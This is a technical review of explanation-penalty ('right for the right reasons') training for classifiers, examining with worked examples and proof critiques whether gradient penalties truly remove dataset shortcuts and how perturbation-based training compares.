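# Whether shortcuts survive right-for-the-right-reasons training: evidence from shifted test data

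## Shortcuts, explanation penalties and the question of removal

A neural network classifier learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the training labels. Any feature that helps predict the label will lower the loss, even if it has nothing to do with what the label means. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where people will use the model. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia well in X-ray scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess reasonably well from the hospital alone because pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than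 at others. The misleading feature in a particular dataset, here the token, is called the confounder.

Right-for-the-right-reasons training tries to prevent this by adding a term to the loss. Someone marks the token on the training scans, and the term increases when an explanation of the network's prediction highlights the marked pixels. After training, the explanation usually highlights other pixels, but it is unclear whether the network has stopped using the token or the token has only disappeared from the explanation.

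An ordinary test cannot show whether a shortcut has been removed, because researchers normally hold back a random part of their data for testing, and the held-back scans carry the same tokens as the rest. Geirhos and colleagues show the problem with a toy dataset in which stars always sit at the top right or bottom left of the image and moons in the other two corners. A small network classified new images of this kind easily, but it had learned to rely on location, so it dropped to random guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere.

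### Attributions, input gradients and masks

An attribution scores each input feature, such as a pixel in an image or a word in a text, by how much it contributed to a prediction. The scores for an image can be laid over it as a heat map. The simplest attribution is the input gradient, the derivative of the model's output with respect to its input. If a network gives a scan a 0.90 probability of pneumonia, the input gradient at one pixel is the rate at which that probability would change if the pixel became slightly brighter and all the others stayed the same.

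Input gradients are quick to compute because training already calculates derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, and carrying the same chain-rule calculation one step further back gives the derivative with respect to the input. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) timed them at about half a millisecond per document on a set of newsgroup posts, against 2.59 seconds for LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the input. This difference matters a great deal when the attribution is part of the loss, because training then needs a new one for every example on every pass through the data.

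A mask marks the pixels or words in an input that should not influence the prediction. For an image, it is a grid of the same size with a 1 at each irrelevant pixel and a 0 everywhere else. Drawing masks by hand is slow, but Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) note in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that a program can produce them when the confounder occurs systematically or is easy to recognize. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) did this for photographs of skin lesions with coloured patches beside them. They cut each image into segments and picked out those whose colour was far from that of skin.

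Some confounders cannot be isolated with a pixel mask. When the confounder is the corner in which a star sits, for example, masking that corner would also mask the star. Rieger and colleagues faced a similar problem with digits whose colour revealed the label. They penalised any contribution from individual pixels in isolation, so the network had to rely on combinations of pixels.

### The gradient penalty

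Ross and colleagues train on the following loss, where *n* runs over the *N* training examples, *d* over the *D* input features and *k* over the *K* classes:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term, which they label "right answers", is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Here ŷ is the probability the network gives to a class, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so each example contributes minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability. A probability of 0.9 contributes about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 contributes about 2.3.

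The middle term ("right reasons") penalizes the gradient of the summed log class probabilities with respect to each input feature. Multiplying by the mask A discards every feature marked 0, leaving only the output's sensitivity to the confounder's pixels. The loss squares this sensitivity, so that increases and decreases count equally, and weights the total by λ₁. If the mask is all zeros, the term is zero. If it is all ones, the term discourages sensitivity to anything in the image, an older technique that can improve generalization without any knowledge of confounders. The last term is weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, with λ₂ set to 0.0001 in these experiments.

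Why the logarithms? Ross and colleagues report simply that this version worked best, and that summing over the classes gave slightly more stable results than using the predicted class alone. The two-class case suggests a reason. Let p be the probability of one class and s the slope, at some pixel, of the raw score from which the network computes p. The gradient of the probability itself is p(1 − p)s, and the gradient of the summed logarithms is (1 − 2p)s. At p = 0.99 the former is about 0.01s and the latter about −0.98s. A penalty on the plain probability would therefore hardly touch an example on which the network is already confident, and by the end of training it is confident on most of them. (The summed version has a blind spot of its own at p = 0.5, where it is zero.)

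Ross and colleagues set λ₁ to 1000 for most of their experiments. The value matters only for how it balances the penalty against the cross-entropy, and *Right for Better Reasons* (Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, 2021) used 10 for the same penalty on a similar digit task with a smaller network. Researchers normally choose such a weight by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the confounder, this method favours a network that uses it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are roughly equal in size. In their tests, an error of a factor of ten did little harm, but a far larger λ₁ made the cross-entropy negligible and left the network's predictions no better than chance.

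Later methods question two design choices in the penalty. First, it only shrinks gradients on irrelevant features and does not require large ones on relevant features, since nobody knows how large those should be, and far from the decision boundary they should often be small. Second, it leaves the confounder in the image. One could instead blank out the masked pixels before training, and Bekkemoen and Langseth (2021) remark in *Correcting Classification* that if the irrelevant features were known in advance, this kind of preprocessing would make a new training technique unnecessary. Ross and colleagues argue that masks are often imprecise, so a soft penalty is safer than deleting everything the mask covers.

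The argument for explanation penalties is that if an explanation faithfully describes how a model behaves, forcing the explanation to match what experts know should force the behaviour to match it too. Input gradients are faithful in the strict sense that they are exact derivatives of the model, not of a simpler approximation to it. But a derivative describes the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of one training image, and the conclusion is about images on which the confounder looks quite different, so a small gradient need not mean that the model ignores the confounder. Rieger and colleagues state the premise openly, prefacing their method with "assuming a truthful explanation method". Heo and colleagues doubt that a truthful explanation is enough, since constraining the explanations of individual examples may fail to reduce the shortcut over the whole range of possible inputs. Ghitu,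 Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, question the premise itself, because gradient attributions can change drastically under imperceptible changes to the input, even where the prediction stays the same.

### Penalties on other attributions

The scheme does not require input gradients. Heo and colleagues give a general form that multiplies each feature's importance score by the mask, squares the results, sums them and adds the total to the loss. Any term of this form is an explanation penalty. The variants below use different attribution methods, and most were motivated by criticisms of the input gradient.

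Rieger and colleagues objected to gradient penalties because the optimizer must differentiate the gradient to minimize them, which by their account more than doubles the memory that training needs. Their method, CDEP, instead uses contextual decomposition, which splits the output of every layer, up to the final class scores, into a part that comes from the marked pixels and a part that holds everything else. CDEP pushes the first part towards zero. The decomposition is computed alongside the network's ordinary forward pass and scores a group of pixels together, including their interactions.

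*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) also penalizes gradients, but takes them with respect to the final convolutional layer, the last stage of an image network that preserves the layout of the picture. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Das and colleagues, 2016) draws its heat maps from the same layer. The maps are coarse because that layer has far fewer positions than the image has pixels.

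Shao and colleagues objected that input gradients ignore how training produced the model. They used influence functions, which measure how a model's parameters would shift if one training example counted for slightly more (Koh and Liang, *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, 2017). The full calculation requires the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Shao and colleagues dropped this inverse by replacing it with the identity matrix, then multiplied the result by the input gradient and penalized the product on masked features.

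For text, Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, used integrated gradients to address saturation. When a model is already certain about an input, small changes to that input barely affect the output, so the gradient can be close to zero even for a word that determined the prediction. Integrated gradients add up the gradients along a straight line from an uninformative baseline input to the real one. Bekkemoen and Langseth also list a penalty on expected gradients, a modified form of the same method.

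Two related methods in the same comparisons use no penalty. HINT rewards attribution on the right region. The counterexample method keeps the loss unchanged and adds copies of the training images with the marked pixels randomized or replaced.

### Removed, reduced or hidden

One measurement that bears on whether a model still uses a confounder is the attribution on the masked region after training. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, measure this with what they call the wrong-reason score. They keep the positive attributions, rescale them to run from 0 to 1, count a pixel as active if it exceeds a threshold (they suggest the average over the test set), and report the share of masked pixels that are active. A score of 0 means that none of the confounder's pixels are active, and a score of 1 means that all of them are.

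The score depends heavily on which attribution method produces the map. On digits with a planted grey square, a network trained with the gradient penalty scored 0 per cent by input gradients and 32 per cent by LIME. A low score from the method used in the penalty is weak evidence that the shortcut was removed, because it shows little more than that training made the penalty small.

The other measurement is accuracy on a shifted test, a test set in which the confounder no longer correlates with the label as it did in training. In the pneumonia case, this could be a set of scans with the tokens cropped out, or with tokens from the wrong hospitals pasted in. The pasted version is a decoy-swapped test, in which the experimenter randomizes a planted confounder or replaces it with that of another class. When the data contain natural exceptions, such as pneumonia patients at a hospital that sees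 few of them, researchers often report worst-group accuracy. They sort the test examples into groups, usually by label and confounder, and give the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

Each measurement can come out either way, which gives four outcomes.

| | Accuracy holds when the confounder changes | Accuracy falls when the confounder changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Little attribution on the masked region** | Removed, and the map agrees | Hidden |
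| **Much attribution on the masked region** | Removed, though the map still shows the confounder | In open use, as in a typical unpenalized model |

A confounder is *removed* if changing it does not change the model's predictions. This definition concerns only behaviour, so it covers both cells on the left, whatever the attribution map looks like. The lower left cell does occur in practice. Friedrich and colleagues found networks whose accuracy on clean test images had recovered while some of their attribution maps still highlighted the confounder, and warned that such explanations need careful handling.

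A confounder is *hidden* if the attribution on it is small but predictions still depend on it. This outcome should worry anyone who relies on heat maps, because the map will look normal.

*Reduced* means that predictions change less than they did without the penalty. It has no cell of its own because it is a matter of degree. Judging it requires a comparison with the unpenalized model, which is the same network trained on labels alone (called "vanilla" or ERM, for empirical risk minimization, in papers). Suppose the unpenalized pneumonia network scores 95 per cent on ordinary scans and 60 per cent on scans with swapped tokens, and the penalized one scores 94 and 80. The penalty has reduced the dependence on the token but not removed it. Without the unpenalized figures, a reader could not tell whether the 80 per cent was a success or a failure. If the penalized network's map also shows nothing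 at the token, the remaining dependence is hidden, so a confounder can be both reduced and hidden.

The definitions concern whether predictions change, which accuracy measures only indirectly. A network could change its answers on many scans, correcting some and getting others wrong, and still have the same accuracy. Comparing predictions on the same scan before and after editing the token is a direct check, but most papers report accuracy. Where an unpenalized model drops from 95 to 60 per cent, the difference between the two checks is unlikely to matter much.

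All three words apply to one confounder at a time. Friedrich and colleagues note that a model that avoids one wrong reason may adopt another, and that test sets built around known confounders will not catch an unknown one. A network that no longer responds to the metal token may now rely on some other sign of the hospital, and the token would still count as removed in a test that swaps only tokens.

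## How a model can satisfy the penalty and still use the confounder

The gradient penalty does not measure how a network's output changes when the confounder in a training image is replaced with a different one, so the network can fit its training data, bring the penalty to zero and still base its predictions on the confounder.

### Flat steps between the training values

Decoy MNIST, a dataset that Ross and colleagues built, gives a simple example. They added a grey swatch of 4 by 4 pixels to a randomly chosen corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. In the training images the shade of the swatch is 255 − 25*y*, where *y* is the digit and the scale runs from 0 for black to 255 for white, so a 0 comes with shade 255 and a 9 with shade 30. In the test images the shades are random.

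Now imagine a network that works out the digit from the shade *s* by means of a staircase. The step between 4 and 5 could be

$$r(s) = \frac{\max(0,\, s-140) - \max(0,\, s-145)}{5}$$

This function is 0 for every shade up to 140, rises steeply between 140 and 145, and is 1 for every shade from 145 up. At shade 155 the two max terms rise at the same rate and cancel, so the derivative is zero. At shade 130 both terms are constant at zero, so the derivative is zero there too. But moving the swatch from 155 to 130 changes *r* from 1 to 0 and the network's answer from 4 to 5.

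Nine such steps, one for each pair of neighbouring shades, cover all ten digits. Let *v* be 9 minus the sum of the nine steps, so that *v* equals the digit at every training shade. If the network gives each digit *k* the score *c*(*kv* − *k*²/2), the highest score goes to the digit equal to *v*, and with *c* = 10 that digit gets a probability of about 0.99. An ordinary network can compute all of this. The function max(0, ·) is the ReLU, the standard unit in neural networks, and the staircase needs eighteen of them, while the first layer of Ross and colleagues' network had fifty. (The network can obtain *s* by adding one pixel from each corner, because the other three corners are black in almost every MNIST image.)

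This network would classify every training image correctly with a penalty of exactly zero. On test images with shades drawn at random from the same ten, it would be right about one time in ten. Its input gradients would be zero over the whole image, which might make a careful person suspicious. But a network that combined the staircase with some use of the handwriting could produce a normal heat map that highlights the digit and not the swatch.

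The steps do not need to be this sharp. Between two neighbouring training shades, *v* must change by 1 over 25 units, an average slope of 0.04 per unit, but the penalty requires the slope to be zero only at the ten training shades themselves. A gentle curve that levels off briefly at each of them would satisfy the penalty. More training images would not help, because tens of thousands of images still contain only ten shades. A confounder that varied continuously would help, since *v* would then have to change within very narrow gaps between training values. The gap is widest when a confounder is either present or absent, like a coloured patch beside a skin lesion.

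Ghitu and colleagues describe the general problem with a Taylor expansion. If Δ is a change in the masked pixels and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the input, then

$$f(x+\Delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta$$

The gradient penalty shrinks the middle term but does not affect the last, which grows with the square of the change. In the staircase, even *H* is zero at the training shades, so a penalty on second derivatives at the same images would not catch it. Ghitu and colleagues object that gradient attributions are fragile. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports this objection with a review of work in which researchers altered a network's attribution map while its predictions stayed nearly the same.

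The staircase proves that such a solution exists, but training may not find it. Gradient descent starts from random weights, and handwritten digits are easy to learn by their shapes, so a network under the penalty can readily learn the shapes instead of relying on the swatch. In Ross and colleagues' experiment, the penalized network evidently learned the shapes. The risk of relying on the confounder should be greater where the legitimate features are hard to learn.

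### Cancellation across the classes

The original penalty can also be zero at an image where the gradient of the network's raw score, the logit *z*, is large. In the two-class case, this happens at *p* = 0.5, where *p* = 1/(1 + e^−z^) is the probability of the first class. For a masked pixel *x*, the gradient of log *p* is (1 − *p*)∂*z*/∂*x* and the gradient of log(1 − *p*) is −*p* ∂*z*/∂*x*. The penalty uses their sum, (1 − 2*p*)∂*z*/∂*x*, which is zero at *p* = 0.5 however large ∂*z*/∂*x* is. Suppose that brightening a masked pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 raises *z* from 0 to 3. The probability then rises from 0.5 to 0.95, but the penalty at the original image is still zero.

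Cross-entropy is 0.69 per example at *p* = 0.5 and 0.01 at *p* = 0.99, so training pushes most examples away from *p* = 0.5. The cancellation therefore mainly affects images whose predictions remain near 0.5, which are also the images where a small change in the confounder is most likely to flip the predicted class.

With more than two classes, the cancellation can occur at a confident prediction as well. The calculation needs the derivative of a log-probability with respect to each class's raw score. *A Note on Knowledge Distillation Loss Function for Object Classification* (2021) derives it for the cross-entropy loss. With the sign reversed, the derivative of log *p~k~* with respect to *z~i~* is 1 − *p~i~* if *i* = *k* and −*p~i~* otherwise. Adding these up over all *K* classes gives 1 − *Kp~i~*, so the gradient in the penalty is

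$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k = \sum_{i=1}^{K}(1-Kp_i)\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}$$

The penalty on a masked pixel is zero when the gradients of the class scores, each multiplied by 1 − *Kp*ₖ, sum to zero, where *K* is the number of classes and *p*ₖ is the probability of class *k*. This happens when every class has probability 1/*K* (*p* = 0.5 with two classes), but it can also happen when the network is certain. Suppose there are three classes, and brightening a masked pixel lowers the score of class 1 at rate *a*, leaves class 2 unchanged and raises class 3 at rate *a*. If the network is certain of class 2, the multipliers are 1, −2 and 1, and the sum is −*a* + 0 + *a* = 0. The penalty on this image is zero for any *a*, although a large enough change in the pixel would switch the prediction to class 1 or class 3. If class 2 is correct, the cross-entropy is also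 close to zero, so the cancellation does not raise the training loss.

Decoy MNIST has the same kind of order, because darker swatches go with higher digits. If a straight line, *v* = (255 − *s*)/25, replaces the staircase and the scores stay the same, the formula gives a gradient proportional to 4.5 − *y* for a confident prediction of digit *y*. After squaring, the penalty is 81 times as large on a 0 or a 9 as on a 4 or a 5, though the network depends on the shade equally in all four cases. This shortcut would probably not survive, since all the digits share the same parameters and the 0s and 9s would force the slope down. But because of the uneven weighting, the size of the penalty on an image is a poor measure of how much the confounder matters there.

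### What later versions penalize

Later versions of the penalty often keep the name but use a different quantity. The table gives the gradient at a masked pixel for four choices of this quantity in the two-class case, where *p* is the probability of the correct class and *g* is the slope of the logit at that pixel.

| Quantity whose gradient the penalty shrinks | Gradient | At *p* = 0.5 | At *p* = 0.9 | At *p* = 0.99 |
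|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | *p*(1 − *p*)*g* | 0.25*g* | 0.09*g* | 0.01*g* |
| Log-probability of the correct class | (1 − *p*)*g* | 0.5*g* | 0.1*g* | 0.01*g* |
| Sum of log-probabilities over the classes | (1 − 2*p*)*g* | 0 | −0.8*g* | −0.98*g* |
| Log-odds of the correct class | *g* | *g* | *g* | *g* |

The second row comes from Critical Data's *Explanation Regularization (M05 RRR) API*, the documentation of a software library for detecting and mitigating shortcuts. The entry cites Ross and colleagues, but its code takes the gradient of only the correct class's log-probability, not of the sum over classes. This avoids the cancellation at *p* = 0.5, but the penalty fades as the network becomes confident. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which is about tracing a language model's outputs to its training data, derives the same factor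 of 1 − *p* and shows that it makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish as *p* approaches 1. The gradient of the log-odds with respect to the raw scores does not vanish.

Because the penalized gradient includes a factor of 1 − *p*, a network can satisfy the penalty more simply than with the staircase, by becoming more confident. Suppose a network uses only the confounder, with slope *g*, and gives the correct class of a training image a probability of 0.99. Doubling its logits doubles the slope to 2*g* but cuts 1 − *p* from 0.01 to about 0.0001, so the penalized gradient drops from 0.01*g* to about 0.0002*g*. The cross-entropy also drops, so only weight decay opposes the change, and the network depends on the confounder as much as before. Early in training, while *p* is near 0.5, the penalty is strong and may steer the network away from the confounder. But Critical Data's code is for fine-tuning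 an existing model, and a model that has already learned the shortcut is likely to be confident on most of the images when the penalty first applies.

Heo and colleagues and Ghitu and colleagues write the penalty with the gradient of the model *f*, a notation that does not specify which of these quantities *f* stands for. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, penalize the gradient of a weighted sum of the model's outputs with respect to a layer inside the network, along a direction that represents the confounder. They found that choosing each weight as +1 or −1 at random, for each output and each example, worked better than setting every weight to 1. This may be because the outputs' gradients along the penalized direction, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, can cancel in a plain sum, as in the three-class example. With independent random signs, the cross terms average to zero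 and the expected penalty is *a*₁² + *a*₂² + …, which is zero only if every output is insensitive to the confounder.

Random signs prevent gradients from canceling at a training image, and log-odds prevent them from fading there. Neither helps with the staircase, because all of its outputs are flat at the training shades.

### Why flat gradients need a smooth function

Heo and colleagues tried to prove that the problem goes beyond constructed examples. They analysed a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that one can update on data, much as one updates a belief about a single number. Before any data, the distribution says only how similar the function's values at two points should be. In their version the similarity is

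$$k(x,\tilde x) = \exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_i \frac{(x_i-\tilde x_i)^2}{\theta_i^2}\Big)$$

The length scale θ~i~ sets how far one must move along feature *i* before the function's value can change much, so a large θ~i~ means the function is smooth along that feature. Gaussian processes suit this question because the derivative of a Gaussian process is also a Gaussian process, so one can include a zero gradient at a point as an observation alongside the labels. This corresponds to a gradient penalty that training has satisfied perfectly.

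A case with two training points is small enough to solve by hand. Let the first feature be legitimate and the second the shortcut. The training points are (0, 0) with label −1 and (1, 1) with label +1, so either feature predicts the label. Give both features the same length scale θ, and require the gradient with respect to the shortcut to be zero at both points. Then move the shortcut of the second point back to 0 and look at the mean prediction at (1, 0). With *L* = 1/θ² and *q* = e^−L^, it is

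$$f(1,0) = \frac{L\,q^{3/2}}{(1-q)\,\big(1+(1-L)q\big) - L\,q^2}$$

When the shortcut changes, a function that used only the legitimate feature would still predict +1. Without the gradient condition, the prediction is 0 for every θ, because the two features are interchangeable. With the condition, it is 0.01 for θ = 0.5, 0.45 for θ = 1, 0.86 for θ = 2 and 0.98 for θ = 5. The gradients at the training points are exactly zero in all four cases, yet changing the shortcut removes almost the whole prediction at θ = 0.5 and hardly affects it at θ = 5.

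Theorem 1 of Heo and colleagues is a general statement of this kind. They place a Gamma distribution with parameters α and β over each 1/θ~i~², so the average of 1/θ~i~² is α/β, and a small α/β means smooth functions. With zero gradients on the second feature at every training point, they derive

$$f(x+[0,\delta]^\top) - f(x) \;\ge\; \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\big)$$

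The left side is the change in the prediction when the second feature moves by δ, and Θ(·) means "of the order of". The change is at least proportional to α/β, so by this result it can vanish only if α/β is close to zero, which makes the function smooth in every direction. Heo and colleagues argue that one cannot avoid this by giving only the shortcut a long length scale, because a deep network has no separate smoothness setting for each feature. In practice, they say, one can only smooth the whole function, for instance with weight decay.

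The theorem is narrow in scope, and its proof is loose. It concerns regression with two inputs, not a trained classifier with thousands of pixels. The derivation assumes that δ is far smaller than the distance from *x* to any training point along the second feature, so it covers only small changes at points well away from the data. A shifted test usually makes a large change to an image that otherwise resembles the training images. The proof also uses Bernoulli's inequality to bound powers linearly, then multiplies those bounds by coefficients that may be negative, which would reverse the direction of the bound. When averaging over the length scales, it treats some coefficients as fixed even though they depend on those scales.

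The order term also hides a dependence on the labels. If every training label were 0, the mean prediction would be 0 everywhere and the second feature would have no influence, whatever the value of α/β. The theorem is therefore better evidence for a tendency than for a guaranteed amount of leakage. The two-point case shows the same tendency without these approximations.

### The toy network and the ReLU result

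Heo and colleagues checked the prediction on a three-layer neural network. They trained it on points in a plane, with a label that should not depend on the vertical coordinate, and penalized the gradient in the vertical direction. A network that ignores the vertical coordinate has vertical decision boundaries. Without weight decay, the boundary ran almost vertically past each training point but curved between points, so moving a point up or down could carry it across the boundary. With weight decay of strength 1, the boundary became straight. A network trained to keep its predictions when the vertical coordinate changed had nearly vertical boundaries even without weight decay.

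The evidence consists of pictures of one small problem, without accuracy figures, but the boundary is curved, as the theorem predicts. It also comes from a trained network, whereas the staircase was built by hand. The amount of weight decay matters in practice. Ross and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.0001, which is far below 1, although the two numbers are not strictly comparable because the losses may be on different scales.

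In an appendix Heo and colleagues extend the analysis to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units,

$$f(x) = \sum_j \beta_j \max\Big(0,\; \sum_i w_{ji}x_i + b_j\Big)$$

where β~j~ is now an output weight. Each unit is either off, contributing nothing, or on, contributing a straight slope. A zero gradient on the confounder at a training image means that the slopes of the units that are on cancel there. When the confounder changes, some units switch on and others off, and the slopes no longer have to cancel. The staircase works in exactly this way. At shade 155 both units of the step are on with opposite slopes, at 130 both are off, and between 145 and 140 only one is on.

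Heo and colleagues conclude that the change in the output is of the order of (‖β‖² + ‖w‖²)‖Δx‖, the total squared size of the weights times the size of the change in the input. Their last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives only an upper bound, so they show that small weights keep the leak small, not that large weights cause one. The same bound holds for a network of this type trained without a gradient penalty, because a ReLU unit's output cannot change by more than its input does. The proposition therefore supports using weight decay, but it does not show that the gradient penalty adds any protection once the confounder moves away from its training value.

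### Over-smoothing

If zero gradients at the training images are reliable only for smooth functions, more weight decay could help, but Ghitu and colleagues argue that it does not distinguish between features. It makes the network less sensitive to the confounder and also hampers learning from the legitimate parts of the image.

The penalty can have the same effect by itself. It measures the absolute size of the gradient on the masked pixels, so a network can lower it by shrinking all its gradients. Suppose a two-class network has a logit of 4.6 on some image, which is a probability of 0.99, and all its logits are halved. The probability falls to 0.91 and the cross-entropy rises from 0.01 to 0.10. A penalty on the logit's gradient falls to a quarter of its old value, and the original version with summed log-probabilities falls to about 17 per cent, because 1 − 2*p* also shrinks in magnitude.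 Every decision stays the same, and the confounder has the same influence relative to the rest of the image. With a large λ₁, the reduction in the penalty easily outweighs the extra cross-entropy.

In this example the network loses only confidence. In training, the layers that respond to the confounder also respond to everything else, so the penalty can flatten the function and reduce accuracy. Heo and colleagues observed this smoothing and attributed it to poorly normalized importance scores, because lowering the scores everywhere also lowers them on the irrelevant features. Dividing the gradient on the masked pixels by the gradient on the remaining pixels would give a measure that does not fall when both shrink by the same factor. On a version of the decoy digits, their gradient-penalized network had a median masked gradient of only 0.0023, but that was still about a quarter of its gradient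 on the digit.

Critical Data's code does not normalize the penalty in this sense. It also averages the cross-entropy over the images in a batch but sums the penalty over them, so doubling the batch size doubles the weight of the penalty relative to the cross-entropy. Someone who changes only the batch size may unintentionally get a smoother network.

Heo and colleagues' results are consistent with a loss of legitimate signal. They trained networks on six classes of ImageNet photographs, using masks that marked the irrelevant regions, and tested them with random noise added to those regions. The unpenalized network scored 87.5 per cent and the gradient-penalized one 82.2 per cent. If the penalty had only weakened the use of the background, the penalized network should have done at least as well as the unpenalized one. On the unaltered photographs, the unpenalized network scored 96.4 per cent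 and the penalized one 88.3 per cent, but some of that difference could come from giving up background cues that help on ordinary test images.

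## Training against changes in the confounder

The staircase network satisfies the gradient penalty because training evaluates the penalty only at the shades in the training set. As a remedy, Heo and colleagues propose changing the masked pixels during training and still requiring the right answer. They argue that an ideal model should keep its prediction however those pixels change.

### The min-max objective

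Their training objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big\{ \ell\big(f(x_n),y_n\big) + \mu \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n+\epsilon\odot m_n),\,y_n\big)\Big\}$$

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, *m* is the mask, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The perturbation ε therefore changes only masked pixels, each by at most the radius κ in either direction. The inner maximum finds the perturbation that most harms the prediction, and the outer minimum adjusts the network's parameters so that even this perturbation has little effect. The weight μ balances the perturbed images against the originals.

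Ordinary adversarial training lets every pixel change by an amount too small for a person to notice. When a mask limits the changes to the swatch, they can be much larger, since it does not matter if the swatch looks quite different.

The radius κ determines which shortcuts the objective can rule out. The staircase is flat for 10 shades on either side of each training shade, which is 10/255 ≈ 0.039 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. At κ = 0.03, the low end of the range from which Heo and colleagues chose the radius for one of their methods, the staircase network would incur no extra loss. Above κ = 0.049, the ranges around neighbouring training shades overlap, and a network that used only the shade would have to output both 4 and 5 at the same shade.

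A subtler shortcut needs a larger radius. Suppose a network uses the handwriting for most digits and the shade only to tell a 3 from an 8, which look alike. Their swatches are 125 shades apart, so the ranges overlap only once κ reaches about 0.25. κ would have to be 0.88 to cover every shade for every digit.

### Noise, search and intervals

The inner maximum is hard to compute because a deep network's loss, as a function of its input, has many local peaks. Heo and colleagues tried three approximations.

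Avg-Ex adds random Gaussian noise to the masked pixels and averages the loss over several draws. It is simple and works with any network, but it minimizes the average loss instead of the worst-case loss.

PGD-Ex searches for the worst case by projected gradient descent, a standard attack on neural networks. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the masked pixels, moves each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has gone beyond κ. Heo and colleagues repeated this seven times per image and saw little gain from more iterations. The search may stop at a local maximum below the true one. On the staircase it may not move at all, because the gradient at a training shade is zero. A random starting point helps, since it may already lie on a step or beyond it.

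IBP-Ex uses interval bound propagation, which calculates limits on what the network can output instead of searching. Suppose a unit in the first layer computes 2*a* − 3*b* + 1, where *a* is a masked pixel with value 0.4, *b* is an unmasked pixel with value 0.1, and κ is 0.2. Then *a* lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and the unit's output lies between 1.1 and 1.9. Each later layer takes the previous layer's intervals as input, up to the class scores. The loss combines the lower bound on the correct class's score with the upper bounds on the others. If that lower bound exceeds all the upper bounds, no change to the masked pixels within radius κ can alter the prediction on that image.

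The limits are valid but often too wide, because interval arithmetic ignores how units depend on one another. If two units both equal *x*, and *x* lies between −1 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −2 to 2. The excess width grows from layer to layer, so in a deep network the loss penalizes outputs that cannot occur. Heo and colleagues therefore advise using IBP-Ex only on networks with fewer than four layers, although their own networks for skin lesions and leaves had four convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. They increased κ gradually during training and usually settled on the largest value at which training still converged.

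Heo and colleagues compared PGD-Ex, which uses a search, with IBP-Ex, which uses a bound, by painting over the coloured patches in lesion images. The PGD-Ex network lost about twice as much accuracy as the IBP-Ex network, though results varied widely between runs. They attribute the difference to searches that stopped at a local maximum.

### Theorem 2 and coverage

Heo and colleagues analysed this kind of training with the same Gaussian process as in their Theorem 1, where the second feature is the shortcut and a small α/β means smooth functions. Theorem 2 states

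$$\big|f(x+[0,\delta]^\top)-f(x)\big| \;\le\; 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}$$

The left side is again the change in the prediction when the shortcut moves by δ. On the right, δ~max~ is the largest change in the shortcut and *f*~max~ is the largest value of the function. The new quantity is *C*, called coverage, although a large *C* means poor coverage. Training covers an input if the loss there is below a small threshold, and *C* is the greatest distance, along the shortcut, from any input to the nearest covered one. If the loss is below the threshold for every value of the shortcut, *C* is 0 and so is the bound. Under Theorem 1, only smoothness could suppress the shortcut, but here good coverage can do it without smoothing.

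The definition has to be read more strictly than its formula. The formula measures distance only along the shortcut, so any correctly classified image with a nearby shade counts as covered, whatever digit it shows. On the decoy digits, *C* would then be at most 12.5 shades even for a network that used only the shade. The proof compares inputs that differ only in the shortcut, so the nearest covered input must have the same legitimate feature. For an image of a 0, it must be a 0 with another shade.

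The proof also has a gap. One step bounds the slope of the function by a multiple of its value at the same point, but this fails for a function that rises from −1 to +1, which has a positive slope where its value is 0. The theorem is still a reasonable guide to the direction of the effect, but the size of the bound is unreliable. In practice, coverage also depends on how well training solves the inner maximization.

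### Many masked features

Heo and colleagues show in Proposition 1 how a poor approximation can fail. Their example is a linear regression with D + 1 input features. The D masked features all equal the target *y*, so each of them reveals the answer. The one legitimate feature equals *y* plus noise of variance 1/K, so a large K means a reliable feature. With Avg-Ex and perturbations of variance 1, each masked feature gets the weight 1/(K + D) and the legitimate feature gets

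$$w_{D+1}=\frac{K}{K+D}$$

For K = 10 and D = 1, the legitimate feature has a weight of 0.91, so the noise works as intended. For D = 392, half the pixels of an MNIST image, the weight is about 0.025. In that case, if the true value is 2 and all the masked features equal 8, the model predicts 7.85.

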